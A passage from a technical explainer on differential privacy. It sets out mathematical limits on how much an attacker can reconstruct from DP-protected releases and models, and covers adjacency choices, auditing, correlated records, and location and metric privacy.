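
At ρ = 5, an attacker who has a short list of candidates that includes the image can almost certainly identify it, while one who must reconstruct it without candidates gets little more than noise. The total budget is ρ = T/2σ², so the correlation limit equals 1/√(1 + N/2ρ), which reaches 71% at ρ = N/2. The budget must therefore be comparable to the number of pixels before the image becomes visible in the reconstruction, which agrees with the transition at ρ ≈ d.

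Real attackers fall between these two. They don't have the target image in a list, but they know what images look like. *Visual Privacy Auditing with Diffusion Models* (Schwethelm, Kaiser and colleagues, 2024) adds this knowledge to the same attack. A diffusion model learns to turn pure noise into a picture by removing the noise in many small steps. The private gradient is already a noisy picture with a known amount of noise, so the attacker starts at the step with the matching noise level. To keep the result close to the original, the attacker uses a version that adds no randomness along the way.

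They find that the attack's success depends heavily on how similar the diffusion model's training images are to the target, and that neither the worst-case bounds nor those of Ziller and colleagues capture this well. At some noise levels, the attack gets details wrong but still reveals general attributes of the person. This fits the theory of effective dimension, since an attacker who knows the patterns that images follow has fewer unknown values to recover.

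### Pixel error and recognisable faces

All of these bounds on squared error treat every pixel alike, which is a poor guide to whether somebody could recognise the person in a picture. If Alice's portrait comes out at half its proper brightness, the normalised error is 0.25, but she is as recognisable as before. Ziller and colleagues note that their own measure has this problem, because DP-SGD darkens an image when it shrinks the gradient. In their table, raising C from 1 to 10,000 multiplies the minimum squared error by 100 million without changing the privacy guarantee or the correlation at all. (The mutual-information bound avoids this particular problem. It covers every attack, including one that corrects the brightness.)

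A reconstruction can also have a small error without showing what the person looks like. For an attacker who knows nothing about a particular face, the guess with the smallest squared error is the average of thousands of faces, which looks like nobody in particular. An attacker could also get most of a portrait right, including the background, the hair and the lighting, but give it somebody else's eyes. The error would be small because the eyes take up few pixels.

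*From Pixels to Privacy-Sensitive Features* lets the analyst choose what to measure. Besides pixels, it uses LPIPS, which measures visual similarity by running two images through a fixed neural network and comparing the network's internal features. The proof again limits mutual information and then applies rate-distortion theory. The information that training reveals depends only on how DP-SGD samples the data and how much noise it adds, so it is the same for pixels and features. Only the attacker's initial uncertainty has to be recalculated, and the method estimates it from a sample of real images with 95% confidence.

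The results are given as the ratio of the attacker's root-mean-square error to that of the best blind guess. On CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, no attack can get this ratio below 0.513 for pixels or 0.588 for LPIPS features at ε = 16. The model classified the portraits as male or female with 96.1% accuracy, one percentage point less than without DP. At ε = 8, the limit for pixels was between 0.68 and 0.75 on all four image collections tested. These limits hold even against an attacker who sees the model's weights after every training step.

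These guarantees are much weaker than the Gaussian formula would suggest. A budget of ε = 16 at δ = 10⁻⁵ is about ρ = 3.4, which would leave more than 99.9% of the error for a Gaussian record as large as these portraits. Part of the difference is that faces are more predictable than Gaussian noise. Another part is that nobody can measure the entropy of 12,288 dependent numbers from some 44,000 sample images, so the method splits the image into blocks of at most 32 numbers and measures each block separately. It must then assume that everything the training reveals could concern any one block, so it counts the full amount against every block. This assumption lowers the ratio by 0.10 to 0.33. At ε = 32 the guaranteed ratio for pixels is only 0.13 to 0.19, although an actual attack may do much worse.

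A higher ratio for LPIPS than for pixels doesn't show whether a face is recognisable, because LPIPS measures general visual similarity and no particular value marks the point where a reconstructed face becomes recognisable as Alice's. The method could also use features from a network trained to identify people, as long as that network wasn't trained on the protected images. Those features would give a closer measure of the harm in question.

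The guarantee also applies only to the average error over the whole population. In tests with 100 portraits, the average error stayed above the bound, but the bound doesn't rule out a much more accurate reconstruction of a particular person's portrait. If the pattern that Guo and colleagues found on CIFAR-10 also holds for portraits, the people at greatest risk are those whose pictures are least like the rest.

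## Recovering many records at once

The ceiling from Bayes' rule limits what an attacker can learn about one patient. An attacker who wants a copy of the whole table has to guess many records, and DP's guarantee for groups barely limits this. It allows the probability of an output to change by a factor of up to e^(nε) when all n records change, which is about 10⁴³⁴ for 1,000 patients and ε = 1.

Suppose each of the 1,000 patients has a secret bit that is equally likely to be 0 or 1. A blind guess at the whole column is right with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10⁻³⁰¹. No attack on any mechanism with ε = 1 can raise that probability above about 10⁻¹³⁶. The group guarantee, which treats the column as one big record, gives a much weaker bound. It allows the hospital's output to multiply the attacker's odds by 10⁴³⁴, which is enough to make a correct guess almost certain.

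The group guarantee is so weak because it compares the attacker's guess only with its complete opposite, while the attacker has to rule out every column in between as well. There are 1,000 columns that differ from the guess in a single bit. Whatever the hospital published, each of these is at least 1/e, or 37%, as likely as the guess, so together they are at least 368 times as likely. Columns that differ in k bits are each at least e^(−kε) times as likely as the guess. Adding up all of them, with the guess itself, gives a total of (1 + e^(−ε))^n times the probability of the guess. Since all the probabilities sum to 1,

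Pr[whole column right] ≤ (e^ε / (e^ε + 1))^n.

This is the ceiling for a single fair bit, multiplied by itself n times.

### The multi-target theorem

Swanberg and colleagues prove a much more general result. Let β_i be the single-record ceiling for patient i, given the attacker's prior and guess. For any ε-DP mechanism, any output and any number v,

Pr[at least v records recovered] ≤ Pr[S₁ + … + S_n ≥ v],

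where the S_i are independent coin flips and S_i comes up 1 with probability β_i. The technique comes from Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski (2023), in *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run*, who wanted to test whether a training program is as private as its makers claim. They flip a coin for each of many training examples to decide whether to include it, train one model, and count how many of the coin flips an attacker can guess. Swanberg and colleagues extend the proof from these fair coins to other kinds of secrets and to approximate recovery.

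The proof goes through the records one at a time, with the published output held fixed, which also fixes the attacker's guesses. Suppose somebody reveals the patients' true records in order and checks each guess. Because the records are independent, revealing some doesn't change the prior for the next one, so the single-record ceiling still applies to it. Each guess therefore has at most a β_i chance of being right, however the earlier guesses turned out.

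Adding up the single-record ceilings gives the limit on the average number of correct guesses, which at ε = 1 is 731 out of 1,000 fair bits. But an average of 731 could come from a mechanism that reveals the whole column 46% of the time and nothing otherwise. The theorem rules out such a mechanism under pure DP, where the chance of guessing at least 800 bits correctly at ε = 1 is below one in a million.

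The theorem requires the records to be independent under the attacker's prior. If they are not, as with the records of twins, the ceiling can be too low. The theorem also requires success to be measured by the number of records recovered. The rule for what counts as recovered can accept near misses and may depend on all of the attacker's guesses, but not on anybody else's record. The theorem doesn't cover an attacker who is scored on finding pairs of patients with the same diagnosis, because that score depends on two records at a time. Swanberg and colleagues leave such measures as an open problem.

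An attacker can make more guesses than there are patients. Suppose each patient has a random nine-digit number, and the attacker lists a million different numbers. If the attacker makes the list without any data, each patient's number has a 0.1% chance of being on it, so the list should contain about one of the 1,000 true numbers. At ε = 1, that chance can rise to at most 0.27% per patient, so the list can contain at most 2.7 true numbers on average.

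An attacker can also guess about only some of the patients. In Steinke and colleagues' version, which covers fair coins, an attacker who makes r guesses and skips everybody else can do no better than if each guess were an independent coin flip whose probability of being correct equals the same ceiling. At ε = 1, at most 73 of the attacker's 100 most confident guesses are therefore correct on average. Pure DP thus prevents what happened when the hospital answered queries from a random half of its records, where the attacker could list some of the diabetics without error.

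### A thousand random bits

For 1,000 fair bits, the theorem gives these limits:

| ε | Average number right, at most | Chance that all 1,000 are right, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 525 | 10⁻²⁸⁰ |
| 1 | 731 | 10⁻¹³⁶ |
| ln 9 ≈ 2.2 | 900 | 10⁻⁴⁶ |
| 5 | 993 | 0.1% |
| ln 1,000 ≈ 6.9 | 999 | 37% |
| 10 | 999.95 | 96% |

At ε = 2.2, the attacker can already produce an accurate copy of the column, with 900 entries correct compared with 500 from blind guessing, but the chance of a perfect copy is still negligible.

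The share of correct entries depends only on ε. A copy that is 90% right needs ε = ln 9, whether the hospital has 1,000 patients or a million. The ε needed for an exact copy grows with the number of patients, n. On average, at least n/(e^ε + 1) bits are wrong, and this number must fall to about one or less, which happens when ε reaches about ln n. The chance of an exact copy is at most about exp(−n·e^(−ε)), which is 37% at ε = ln n and 50% at ε = ln n + 0.37. For 10,000 patients, ln n is 9.2, and for a million it is 13.8.

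So DP with a moderate budget blocks exact recovery of a large dataset, but it may allow an attacker to reconstruct a copy in which most records are correct. The gap between exact and approximate recovery grows only logarithmically with n.

Secrets that are harder to guess raise both thresholds. If each patient's secret is one of m equally likely values, each threshold rises by ln(m − 1). For 1,000 random nine-digit numbers, recovering 90% of them requires ε ≈ 22.9, and a 37% chance of recovering all of them requires ε ≈ 27.6.

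### What δ adds for a whole dataset

When δ is above zero, the single-record ceiling can fail for some records. Swanberg and colleagues show that the number of recovered records is then at most the number of successful coin flips plus the number of these failures, which averages nδ. The simplest form of their bound adds nδ to the probability of recovering v or more records. With 1,000 patients and δ = 10⁻⁵, this adds one percentage point, which makes little difference to a probability near one half but is vastly larger than 10⁻¹³⁶.

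The bound is tighter if we account for how many failures the attacker needs. At ε = 1 the coin flips provide about 731 correct bits, so a perfect copy requires nearly 300 failures at once. Since the average number of failures is only 0.01, the probability of this is at most about 0.01/300, or 3 in 100,000.

No proof could reduce this limit to anything near 10⁻¹³⁶, because a mechanism can have ε = 0 and still release the whole table with probability δ, and otherwise nothing. At δ = 10⁻⁵, that mechanism releases a perfect copy once in 100,000 runs on average. For a large dataset and a small ε, the limit on exact recovery depends almost entirely on δ.

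### How much of the budget an attacker can use

Randomised response reaches every limit in the table for 1,000 bits, because each reported bit is correct with the highest probability that ε allows, independently of the others. Other mechanisms with the same ε can reveal far less. If the hospital adds Laplace noise to each bit separately at ε = 1, an attacker who rounds each noisy value to 0 or 1 gets about 697 bits right, compared with 731 under randomised response. The privacy loss reaches its maximum only when the noisy value falls below 0 or above 1, and values in between reveal less about the bit.

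Now suppose the hospital publishes only the total number of diabetics, with Laplace noise at ε = 1. The attacker's best strategy is to mark everybody as diabetic if the published count is above 500 and nobody if it is below. This gets about 513 bits right on average. Publishing the exact count does not satisfy differential privacy for any finite ε, yet the attacker would still get only about 513 right. As the number of patients grows, the share of correct guesses approaches one half. *How Well Can Differential Privacy Be Audited in One Run?* (Keinan, Shenfeld and Ligett, 2025) proves this for counting queries.

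This happens because each patient's effect on the count is mixed with everybody else's, which they call interference. An informed attacker who knows the other 999 bits avoids this problem by subtracting them from the noisy count, and gets the last bit right 70% of the time. Keinan and colleagues give an extreme example in which the mechanism publishes only whether the number of 1s is odd or even. An informed attacker learns the last bit with certainty, so no finite ε applies, but an attacker who knows none of the bits learns nothing about any patient.

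Smaller groups cause less interference. Suppose a hospital network divides its 100,000 patients into groups of ten and publishes the exact number of diabetics in each. The attacker can get about 62% of the bits right by guessing the majority answer in each group. But in about 20 of the 10,000 groups, either everybody is diabetic or nobody is, so the attacker knows all ten bits. This is why Keinan and colleagues distinguish between attackers who must guess about everybody and those who may pick their targets.

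Many overlapping counts also let the attacker separate the patients' effects. With a budget of ρ = 0.5, the attack on 100,000 random groups got about 599 of 1,000 bits right. If the hospital instead uses the same ρ to add Gaussian noise directly to each bit, the attacker gets about 691 right. The budget therefore limits what an attacker can recover, and the mechanism determines how close the attacker can get to that limit.

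### The total amount of information

For ρ-zCDP, Bun and Steinke limit the mutual information between the dataset and the output. If the records are independent, it is at most

nρ

nats. Their proof also takes the records in order: each one adds at most ρ to what the output reveals, even to somebody who already knows the earlier ones.

A column of 1,000 fair bits contains 693 nats of information, and a copy with 90% of the entries right must contain at least 368 of them. Any mechanism that makes such a copy possible therefore needs ρ of at least 0.37. This limit is loose, since Gaussian noise on each bit doesn't give 90% accuracy until ρ is about 3.3. It is even looser for exact recovery, because it allows a perfect copy once ρ reaches 0.69, however many patients there are, whereas Gaussian noise on each of 1,000 bits needs ρ ≈ 20 for a 50% chance of a perfect copy.

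The information limit is more useful for long records. With 1,000 independent portraits and ρ = 1, the output can carry at most 1,000 nats about the whole collection. It can also carry at most one nat about each portrait, so the attacker can't recover a few portraits in full by concentrating the 1,000 nats on them.

If the records depend on each other, the limit rises to n²ρ, because they might all be copies of a single record. For (ε, δ)-DP, *Lower bounds in differential privacy* (De, 2011) shows that no useful limit of this kind exists in general, even when δ is exponentially small. In De's example, the attacker knows that the dataset is one of many candidates, any two of which differ in a large share of their records. The attacker can then almost always identify the right one from a noisy output.

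### Why a small budget excludes blatant non-privacy

A small ε rules out blatant non-privacy, in which an attacker can recover nearly all the secret bits of any dataset. The proof needs only the definition of DP and a dataset whose secret bits are each set by a coin flip.

Let q be the average probability that the attacker's guess at a patient's bit is right. Now flip that patient's true bit and leave the rest of the data alone. By the DP inequality, the attacker still makes the old guess with probability at least (q − δ)/e^ε on average, and that guess is now wrong. But the flipped dataset was just as likely as the original, so the average probability of a wrong guess must still be 1 − q. Therefore 1 − q ≥ (q − δ)/e^ε, which gives

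q ≤ (e^ε + δ)/(e^ε + 1).

*Private Matchings and Allocations* (2013) presents a version of this bound as folklore. When δ = 0, it equals the ceiling for a single fair bit.

How small ε must be depends on the definition of "nearly all". *On the Complexity of Two-Party Differential Privacy* (2021) counts an attack as successful if at most a tenth of the bits are wrong, and notes that this clearly violates (1, 0.1)-DP. This is consistent with the formula, which allows at most 76% of the bits to be right. Under pure DP, randomised response achieves an average of 90% at ε = ln 9, the smallest ε that allows it. The stricter definition requires the share of wrong bits to shrink to zero as n grows. No fixed ε allows that, but at ε = 10 the attacker may have only 5 wrong bits in 100,000, so a mechanism can prevent recovery under the stricter definition and still expose almost every patient's bit.

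This argument, combined with the attacks on noisy counts, also shows how much noise a hospital has to add. De considers a set of random counting queries whose size is proportional to n. Suppose a mechanism has probability at least 3√δ of answering slightly more than half of them with errors below a small multiple of √n. If δ is below 1/20, that mechanism can't be (ε, δ)-DP. The multiple and the number of queries depend on the budget. At δ = 10⁻⁶, 3√δ is 0.3%, so a mechanism that is this accurate in only three of every thousand runs isn't (ε, δ)-DP.

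## Which datasets count as adjacent

The DP inequality only compares adjacent datasets, so two hospitals that both report ε = 2 can protect different things if they define adjacency differently. One may hide whether Alice was ever a patient, while the other hides only the contents of a single letter in her file.

### Adding, removing or replacing a record

Under add/remove adjacency, one dataset has a record that the other lacks, and the two are otherwise identical. This hides whether Alice's record is present. Under replace-one adjacency, both datasets have the same number of records, and one record differs in content. This hides what Alice's record says, even from somebody who knows that she was a patient. (A third version, zero-out adjacency, replaces a record with an empty one. Its guarantee means the same as the add/remove guarantee.)

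A replace-one guarantee doesn't hide the number of records. Publishing the exact number of patients uses no privacy budget under replace-one adjacency, because adjacent datasets always have the same number of records, but under add/remove adjacency it doesn't satisfy differential privacy for any finite ε. An informed attacker who knows of 999 patients and reads that there are 1,000 learns that the dataset contains one more.

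An add/remove guarantee does extend to replacements, but with weaker parameters. Replacing a record amounts to removing it and adding another, so a mechanism that is (ε, δ)-DP under add/remove adjacency is

(2ε, (1 + e^ε)δ)-DP

under replace-one adjacency. At ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, this gives ε = 2 and δ ≈ 3.7 × 10⁻⁵. At ε = 8, the new ε is 16 and δ grows about 3,000-fold.

Whether replacing a record can change the result more than adding or removing one depends on the mechanism. For a count of diabetics it can't, since one patient changes the count by at most 1 either way. In a histogram of ages, a replacement can lower one count and raise another, which doubles the total change. In DP-SGD, adding or removing an example moves the sum of the gradients by at most the clipping length C, but a replacement can move it by 2C if it swaps a gradient of length C for one of the same length that points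 the opposite way.

With Gaussian noise, doubling the sensitivity quadruples ρ. If every training step uses the whole dataset and ρ = 0.5 under add/remove adjacency, then ρ = 2 under replace-one adjacency. At δ = 10⁻⁶, the usual formula gives ε ≈ 5.8 and ε ≈ 12.5 respectively, so ε slightly more than doubles.

The ceiling from Bayes' rule depends on the replace-one ε because it concerns different records that Alice might have. Suppose she is equally likely to be diabetic or not, and a mechanism has ε = 1 under add/remove adjacency. Compared with its probability if she is absent from the dataset, an output can be e times as likely if she is diabetic and 1/e times as likely if she is not. An attacker who sees that output is 88% sure that she is diabetic, whereas the ceiling for ε = 1 under replace-one adjacency is 73%. Averaged over all outputs, the attacker can guess her diagnosis correctly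 at most 82% of the time.

The choice of adjacency matters much less for secrets that are hard to guess. Under either definition, the attacker's average chance of success is at most e^ε times the baseline. For add/remove, this follows from comparing the attacker's guess with the guess they would have made without Alice's record.

### Measuring the difference

Most libraries for DP training, such as Opacus, calculate ε under add/remove adjacency. In *Beyond Membership*, Pradhan, Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues (2025) warn that this overstates the protection for labels and other attributes of people known to be in the data.

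In an audit, the auditor trains a model many times, using one version of a target record in about half the runs and another version in the rest, and measures how often an attacker can tell which version was used. The attacker's error rates give a lower bound on ε. Auditors call a record planted for this purpose a canary.

Pradhan and colleagues constructed a worst case in which the target record's gradient always has length C and all the other gradients are zero. The replacement's gradient also has length C but points the opposite way. The attacker sees the noisy total after 500 steps and calculates whether the target or the replacement makes that total more likely.

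For models trained on real data, they used two kinds of canary:

- A gradient canary puts a made-up gradient straight into the training. They first ran a training session to find the parameter that changed least. The canary's gradient is C for that parameter and zero for all others, and its replacement has −C instead of C. The attacker checks which way the parameter moved.
- An input canary goes in as an ordinary training example. They took an example that a model trained without DP was least confident about, and replaced it with an artificial input, the same input with a wrong label, or another real example. In each case they looked for a replacement whose gradient pointed as nearly as possible the opposite way. The attacker compares the finished model's scores for the two versions.

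In the worst-case test, the measured ε was above the add/remove figure and close to the replace-one figure. Pradhan and colleagues got similar results with gradient canaries when they retrained the last layer of an image classifier on 500 pictures, using 2,500 models per audit. Input canaries also gave an ε above the add/remove figure in that setting, most clearly when each training step used a large share of the data. But when they trained a small network from scratch on 50,000 shopping records, input canaries gave an ε below the add/remove figure. No audit showed more leakage than the replace-one figure allows.

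The add/remove guarantee still held, since it doesn't cover replacements at the stated ε. The attacker only had to choose between two known versions that the auditors had made as different as they could, which is far easier than reconstructing an unknown record. Pradhan and colleagues recommend that anyone who wants to protect the content of records calculate the replace-one ε directly for the training procedure, because this gives a smaller value than the general conversion.

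### What counts as one record

The data holder also has to choose the unit of privacy, which is whatever may change between two adjacent datasets. It could be a row, a sequence of text, or all the data from one user or one household. The bounds of Swanberg and colleagues apply to any of these units, as long as the mechanism protects that unit.

Suppose a hospital trains a language model on its letters, cut into sequences, with ε = 2 and δ = 10⁻⁶ for each sequence. One passage, which includes Alice's random nine-digit insurance number, appears in 20 sequences. To hide the passage, the guarantee would have to cover a change to all 20. By the rule for groups, ε becomes 20 × 2 = 40, which allows a probability to change by a factor of about 2 × 10¹⁷. The total δ is

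(1 + e² + e⁴ + … + e³⁸) × 10⁻⁶ ≈ 4 × 10¹⁰.

A δ above 1 means no guarantee at all, and with these parameters it happens from the eighth copy onwards.

Gaussian noise allows a better calculation, because the privacy parameter ρ for one record becomes k²ρ for a group of k records. If the training behaves like a single Gaussian release, ε = 2 corresponds to ρ ≈ 0.068. For 20 copies, ρ ≈ 27, which corresponds to ε ≈ 66 at the same δ. The bound 1 − f(baseline) then limits an attacker's chance of recovering the insurance number to about 9 in a billion if it appears once and 91% if it appears 20 times.

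Deleting exact duplicates helps, but the number may also appear in differently worded letters. It is more reliable to make the patient the unit, for example by adding up the gradients of all Alice's letters and clipping the total to C. All her letters then count as one change. But each letter then has less influence on the model, while the noise stays the same. If the number also appears in her husband's letters, the unit would have to be the household.

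In network data, one person can appear in many training examples even without duplicates. When a model is trained on a social network, each example is often one person together with everybody within a few links. Saha, Jacob and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Privately from Graphs*, calculate the privacy loss when one person's attributes and links may all change. If everybody has at most 10 outgoing links and each example extends two links out, one such change can affect up to 221 examples. If each batch contains 1% of the examples, it would then include about two affected examples on average, whereas ordinary accounting would assume one in every hundred batches. Saha and colleagues reduce the leakage by randomly dropping links when they build the examples.

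Successive readings from one person raise the same problem. Suppose a monitor records every minute whether Alice is active, and the hospital publishes her number of active minutes in an hour with Laplace noise at ε = 0.5 per reading. If she either rests or exercises for the whole hour, the true count is 0 or 60. The noise has a standard deviation of only 2.8, so anyone can tell which she did. Protecting the whole hour as one unit would raise the standard deviation to 170.

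That may be more noise than necessary if the readings are only loosely related. *Privacy-preserving Analysis of Correlated Data* (2016) handles such readings with Pufferfish, a generalisation of DP in which the data holder specifies what to hide and how the data might be correlated. The main difficulty with Pufferfish at the time was that few mechanisms satisfied it.

### Secrets in other people's records

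Duplicates and repeated readings all come from Alice, so a larger privacy unit can cover them. Her relatives' records are harder to cover because they reveal things about her but aren't hers.

Suppose Bob lives with nine relatives, and a disease is so contagious that either all ten have it or none do, with equal probability. The hospital publishes the number of cases at their address with Laplace noise at ε = 1. The true count is 0 or 10, so an attacker who checks whether the published number is above 5 is right about Bob 99.7% of the time. If Bob's chance of having the disease were still 50% but independent of his relatives' status, the attacker could be right at most 73% of the time.

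DP has still done what it guarantees, because Bob's own record made almost no difference. If he withdraws it, the true count is 0 or 9, and the attacker is still right 99.4% of the time. The 73% ceiling doesn't apply because the ten records change together, like those of the twins.

In *No Free Lunch in Data Privacy* (2011), Daniel Kifer and Ashwin Machanavajjhala argued that no definition can provide both privacy and useful results without assumptions about how the data arose. They objected to the popular claim that DP needs no such assumptions. They also pointed out that hiding a person's record is different from hiding that person's participation. If Bob joins a social network and introduces two of his friends to each other, deleting his record does not remove the link between them.

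In *Differential Privacy is Vulnerable to Correlated Data*, Mittal, Liu and Chakraborty used data from Gowalla, a location-sharing social network, to show that an attacker who knew about a user's friendships could infer the user's location from DP outputs. They concluded that DP implicitly assumes independent records, and proposed "dependent differential privacy", which adds more noise when records are related. This method requires the data holder to know how strongly each pair of records is related, and underestimating this weakens the guarantee.

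Frank McSherry, who co-wrote the 2006 paper that introduced DP, replied in the comments under Mittal and colleagues' post that DP's guarantee holds however the records are related. But it covers only the data that come from a person, not all data about that person. Mittal answered that correlations between records are common in real data, and that engineers often apply DP without checking whether a secret could leak through them. For example, removing your genome from a database may not keep it secret if a close relative's genome is still there. McSherry agreed, but said that whether you may suppress your relative's contribution for that reason is an ethical question, and he doubted that your genome is really your own secret.

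The disagreement is mostly about what counts as privacy. The DP inequality holds in Bob's case, but the attacker still learns his diagnosis. Anyone asking what an attacker can recover has to count that as a successful attack, so the upper limits on recovery require independent records, even though the definition of DP doesn't. Swanberg and colleagues even write that the replace-one guarantee "inherently breaks down" when records are correlated.

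But some of what an attacker infers from correlations doesn't come from the mechanism's output. McSherry also questioned how the Gowalla experiment measured leakage, and Liu explained that their attacker learns something even at ε = 0, from knowing how the users' locations are related. At ε = 0 the output doesn't depend on the data, so the attacker could have learned that much without it.

*Differential Privacy and Publicly Known Constraints*, a blog post, describes a related criticism, that DP also fails when facts about the dataset are already public. Suppose a table has 10,000 cells, and the hospital once published the exact sum of every two neighbouring cells. It now releases all the cells with Laplace noise at a very small ε of 0.1, which gives a standard deviation of 14. Given the exact sums, any one cell determines all the others, so each noisy count provides a separate estimate of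 the first cell. Averaging the 10,000 estimates reduces the standard deviation to 0.14, so rounding almost always gives the first cell's exact value, and the attacker can then use the sums to recover the rest of the table.

This happens because no two adjacent datasets both fit the published sums. Raising one cell by 1 means lowering its neighbour by 1, raising the next, and so on through the table, so the nearest other dataset that fits differs in thousands of records. A defender of DP would attribute this to the exact sums, which were published without noise and so have no finite ε.

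Definitions that try to account for correlation can fail in other ways. The thesis *Lowering the cost of anonymization* discusses one under which an output is private if somebody could simulate it without the target's record. If the records are strongly correlated, the simulator can fill in the missing record from the others, so publishing the entire table unchanged counts as private.

### Hiding only the fine detail

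Some services need approximate information about a person. When somebody in a Paris café asks a phone app for nearby restaurants, the only record is that person's location. Standard DP would require the app's request to look nearly the same whether it came from Paris or London, so the results would be useless.

Andrés, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues (2012), in *Geo-Indistinguishability*, propose a guarantee that weakens with distance. For any two locations x and x′ and any set E of possible reports,

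Pr[M(x) ∈ E] ≤ e^(ε·d(x, x′)) · Pr[M(x′) ∈ E],

where d is the distance between them and ε is now a privacy loss per unit of distance. In their example, two places 200 metres apart may differ by a factor of 4. Places 400 metres apart may then differ by 4², and places 2 kilometres apart by 4¹⁰, or about a million.

The same formula works with other measures of distance, and the general version is called metric privacy. *Optimal Geo-Indistinguishable Mechanisms for Location Privacy* (2014) points out that standard DP is the case where the distance is the number of records that differ. *Channel Chart Location Privacy Based on Geo-Indistinguishability* (2026) still uses geo-indistinguishability, with the requirement set as a maximum privacy loss within a chosen radius.

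To satisfy the definition, the phone reports a random point whose probability density falls off exponentially with distance from the true location. If the density falls by a factor of 4 every 200 metres, the reported point is within 690 metres of the true one 95% of the time. An attacker who has no other information and treats the reported point as the true location nearly always gets the neighbourhood right, but is within 20 metres less than 1% of the time. To find restaurants within 300 metres of the user, the app requests all restaurants within about a kilometre of the reported point and discards the rest on the phone.

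Prior knowledge can turn this approximate location into an exact one. Andrés and colleagues give the example of an attacker who knows that the user is at an airport but not which one, so a report that reveals the city also reveals the airport. But if the attacker knows that the user is in one of two cafés 200 metres apart, the report can change the odds between them by at most a factor of 4.

The privacy parameters of repeated reports add up as usual, so n reports together have a parameter of nε. A single report is typically off by about 350 metres. If the phone sends 100 independent reports from the user's home, their average is typically off by only 35 metres.

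*Ball Differential Privacy* proposes a different restriction, Ball-DP, which keeps the ordinary DP inequality but counts two datasets as adjacent only if they differ in one record, by at most a distance r. The definition does not directly limit what the output reveals about larger changes. If r is large enough to allow any record to be replaced by any other, Ball-DP becomes standard replace-one DP.

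If each definition allows a factor of 4 at 200 metres, these are the factors at other distances, with δ = 0:

| Distance between two candidates | Standard DP | Metric privacy | Ball-DP, r = 200 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 m | 4 | 1.15 | 4 |
| 200 m | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 km | 4 | 4¹⁰ | no direct limit |

Ball-DP still gives some protection at 2 kilometres if every place in between is also a possible record. Ten steps of 200 metres connect the two places, so the factor is at most 4¹⁰, the same as under metric privacy. At short distances Ball-DP is weaker than metric privacy. If the attacker wants to know which side of a 20-metre-wide street somebody is on, and both sides are equally likely, Ball-DP and standard DP allow 80% accuracy, while metric privacy allows 53%.

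The proposal is meant for models that work on embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a public neural network computes from an image or a text. Similar records usually have embeddings that are close together. For the simple models in the paper, replacing a record changes the fitted weights by at most an amount proportional to the distance between the old and new embeddings, so the noise can shrink in proportion to the radius r. With Gaussian noise, a replacement at a larger distance t has a privacy loss of ε·t/r at the same δ, so in practice the guarantee weakens gradually outside the radius.

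Less noise improves accuracy, sometimes by a wide margin. At ε = 2, a model that sorts bank customers' questions into 77 categories was right 64% of the time under Ball-DP and 27% under standard DP. For news articles, the figures were 86.2% and 85.6%. These results set the radius to the median distance between records with the same label, so the guarantee doesn't cover half of all such pairs. With a radius that covers 95% of the pairs, accuracy on the bank questions was 52%.

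The paper also tests an informed attacker who has ten candidates for the missing record and must pick the right one. Random guessing would succeed 10% of the time. At ε = 8, the theoretical limit on the attacker's success rate is 60% for any radius. The highest success rate against Ball-DP was 41%, on film reviews, compared with 33% against standard DP on the same reviews. But all ten candidates lay inside the protected radius and had the same label, so the test doesn't show how easily an attacker could tell apart the more distant records that Ball-DP protects less.

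The version in the paper also treats records with different labels as infinitely far apart, so no radius covers a change of label. If a hospital trained a model with this guarantee to predict diagnoses from scans, the guarantee would limit what an attacker could learn about details of Alice's scan, but it wouldn't cover her diagnosis.

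## Telling recovered data from a good guess about the population

An attacker can be right about Alice without recovering anything from her record. Suppose an insurer believes that any adult has a 2% chance of lung disease. A hospital then publishes a study of 10,000 smokers, including Alice, and reports how many have the disease, with Laplace noise at ε = 0.1. The noisy count is about 1,500. The insurer knows that Alice smokes, so it now puts her risk at 15% and raises her premium. The noise has a standard deviation of 14 patients, which is too small to change this conclusion, and the insurer would have reached the same conclusion if Alice had not been in the study.

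The odds on Alice's diagnosis have risen by a factor of 8.6, although e^0.1 is only 1.1. The ceiling from Bayes' rule doesn't apply, because the records aren't independent for the insurer. The insurer doesn't know how common the disease is among smokers, so each smoker's record is evidence about the others. An informed attacker would have put Alice's risk at 15% before the hospital published anything.

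A release that prevented this inference would also have to hide the link between smoking and lung disease that the study was meant to investigate. The result may help Alice if it persuades her to stop smoking.

A correct guess is therefore not enough to show that an attacker recovered data. In their survey of attacks, Dwork and colleagues suggest a bar that few people would dispute: the attacker correctly guesses the sickle cell status of 99.999% of the people in a database, and can do so for arbitrary datasets. The second condition rules out an attacker who answers "no" for everybody because the trait is rare. But an analyst with one real dataset can't test an attack on arbitrary ones.

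### Why a fixed baseline fails

Cohen and colleagues doubt that one definition of reconstruction can cover every case, so they ask two narrower questions: what guarantees that a mechanism is safe from reconstruction, and what makes a particular attack convincing. Both questions require the analyst to supply a rule for when the attacker's output z matches the dataset S. The rule might require z to be one image close to an image in S, or a hundred images of which at least one is close.

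Cohen and colleagues show that comparing every attack with the best blind guess, as reconstruction robustness does, can miss real recovery of private data. Suppose each image in a dataset is the Mona Lisa with probability 1/2 and otherwise a photograph of a random citizen. The best blind guess is the Mona Lisa, which almost certainly matches something in a large dataset, so the baseline success rate is practically 100%. Even an attack that outputs a citizen's private photograph from the dataset every time cannot beat that baseline by much.

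They then try counting only outputs that would match a fresh dataset with probability at most some threshold τ. This can exclude the Mona Lisa, but no single τ works in every case. If half of all datasets contain the Mona Lisa, τ has to be below 1/2, or the attacker gets credit for guessing it. But if the data are random bits and the attacker names one patient and that patient's bit, every possible guess matches a fresh dataset with probability exactly 1/2. With τ below 1/2, no such attack would count, even one that was always right.

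### The attacker as its own baseline

Cohen and colleagues' solution is to test the same output on two datasets. Draw S and T independently from the same population, run the mechanism on S alone, and let the attacker compute z from the result. The mechanism is Narcissus-resilient for a given matching rule if, for every attacker,

Pr[z matches S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[z matches T] + δ.

The mechanism never used T, so the right-hand side measures how often the attacker's output would have matched by luck or by knowledge of the population. The attacker competes only with itself, so the name comes from the Greek myth of Narcissus, who became obsessed with his own reflection.

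An attacker who outputs the Mona Lisa matches both datasets, so the inequality holds. An attacker who often outputs a citizen's photograph from S breaks the inequality, because that photograph almost never matches T. The baseline also depends on how hard the task is. If the data are random bits and the attacker has to name ten patients and all their bits, z matches T once in 1,024 attempts on average. At ε = 1 and δ = 0, it can match S at most 2.7 times in 1,024 on average.

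### Where differential privacy fits

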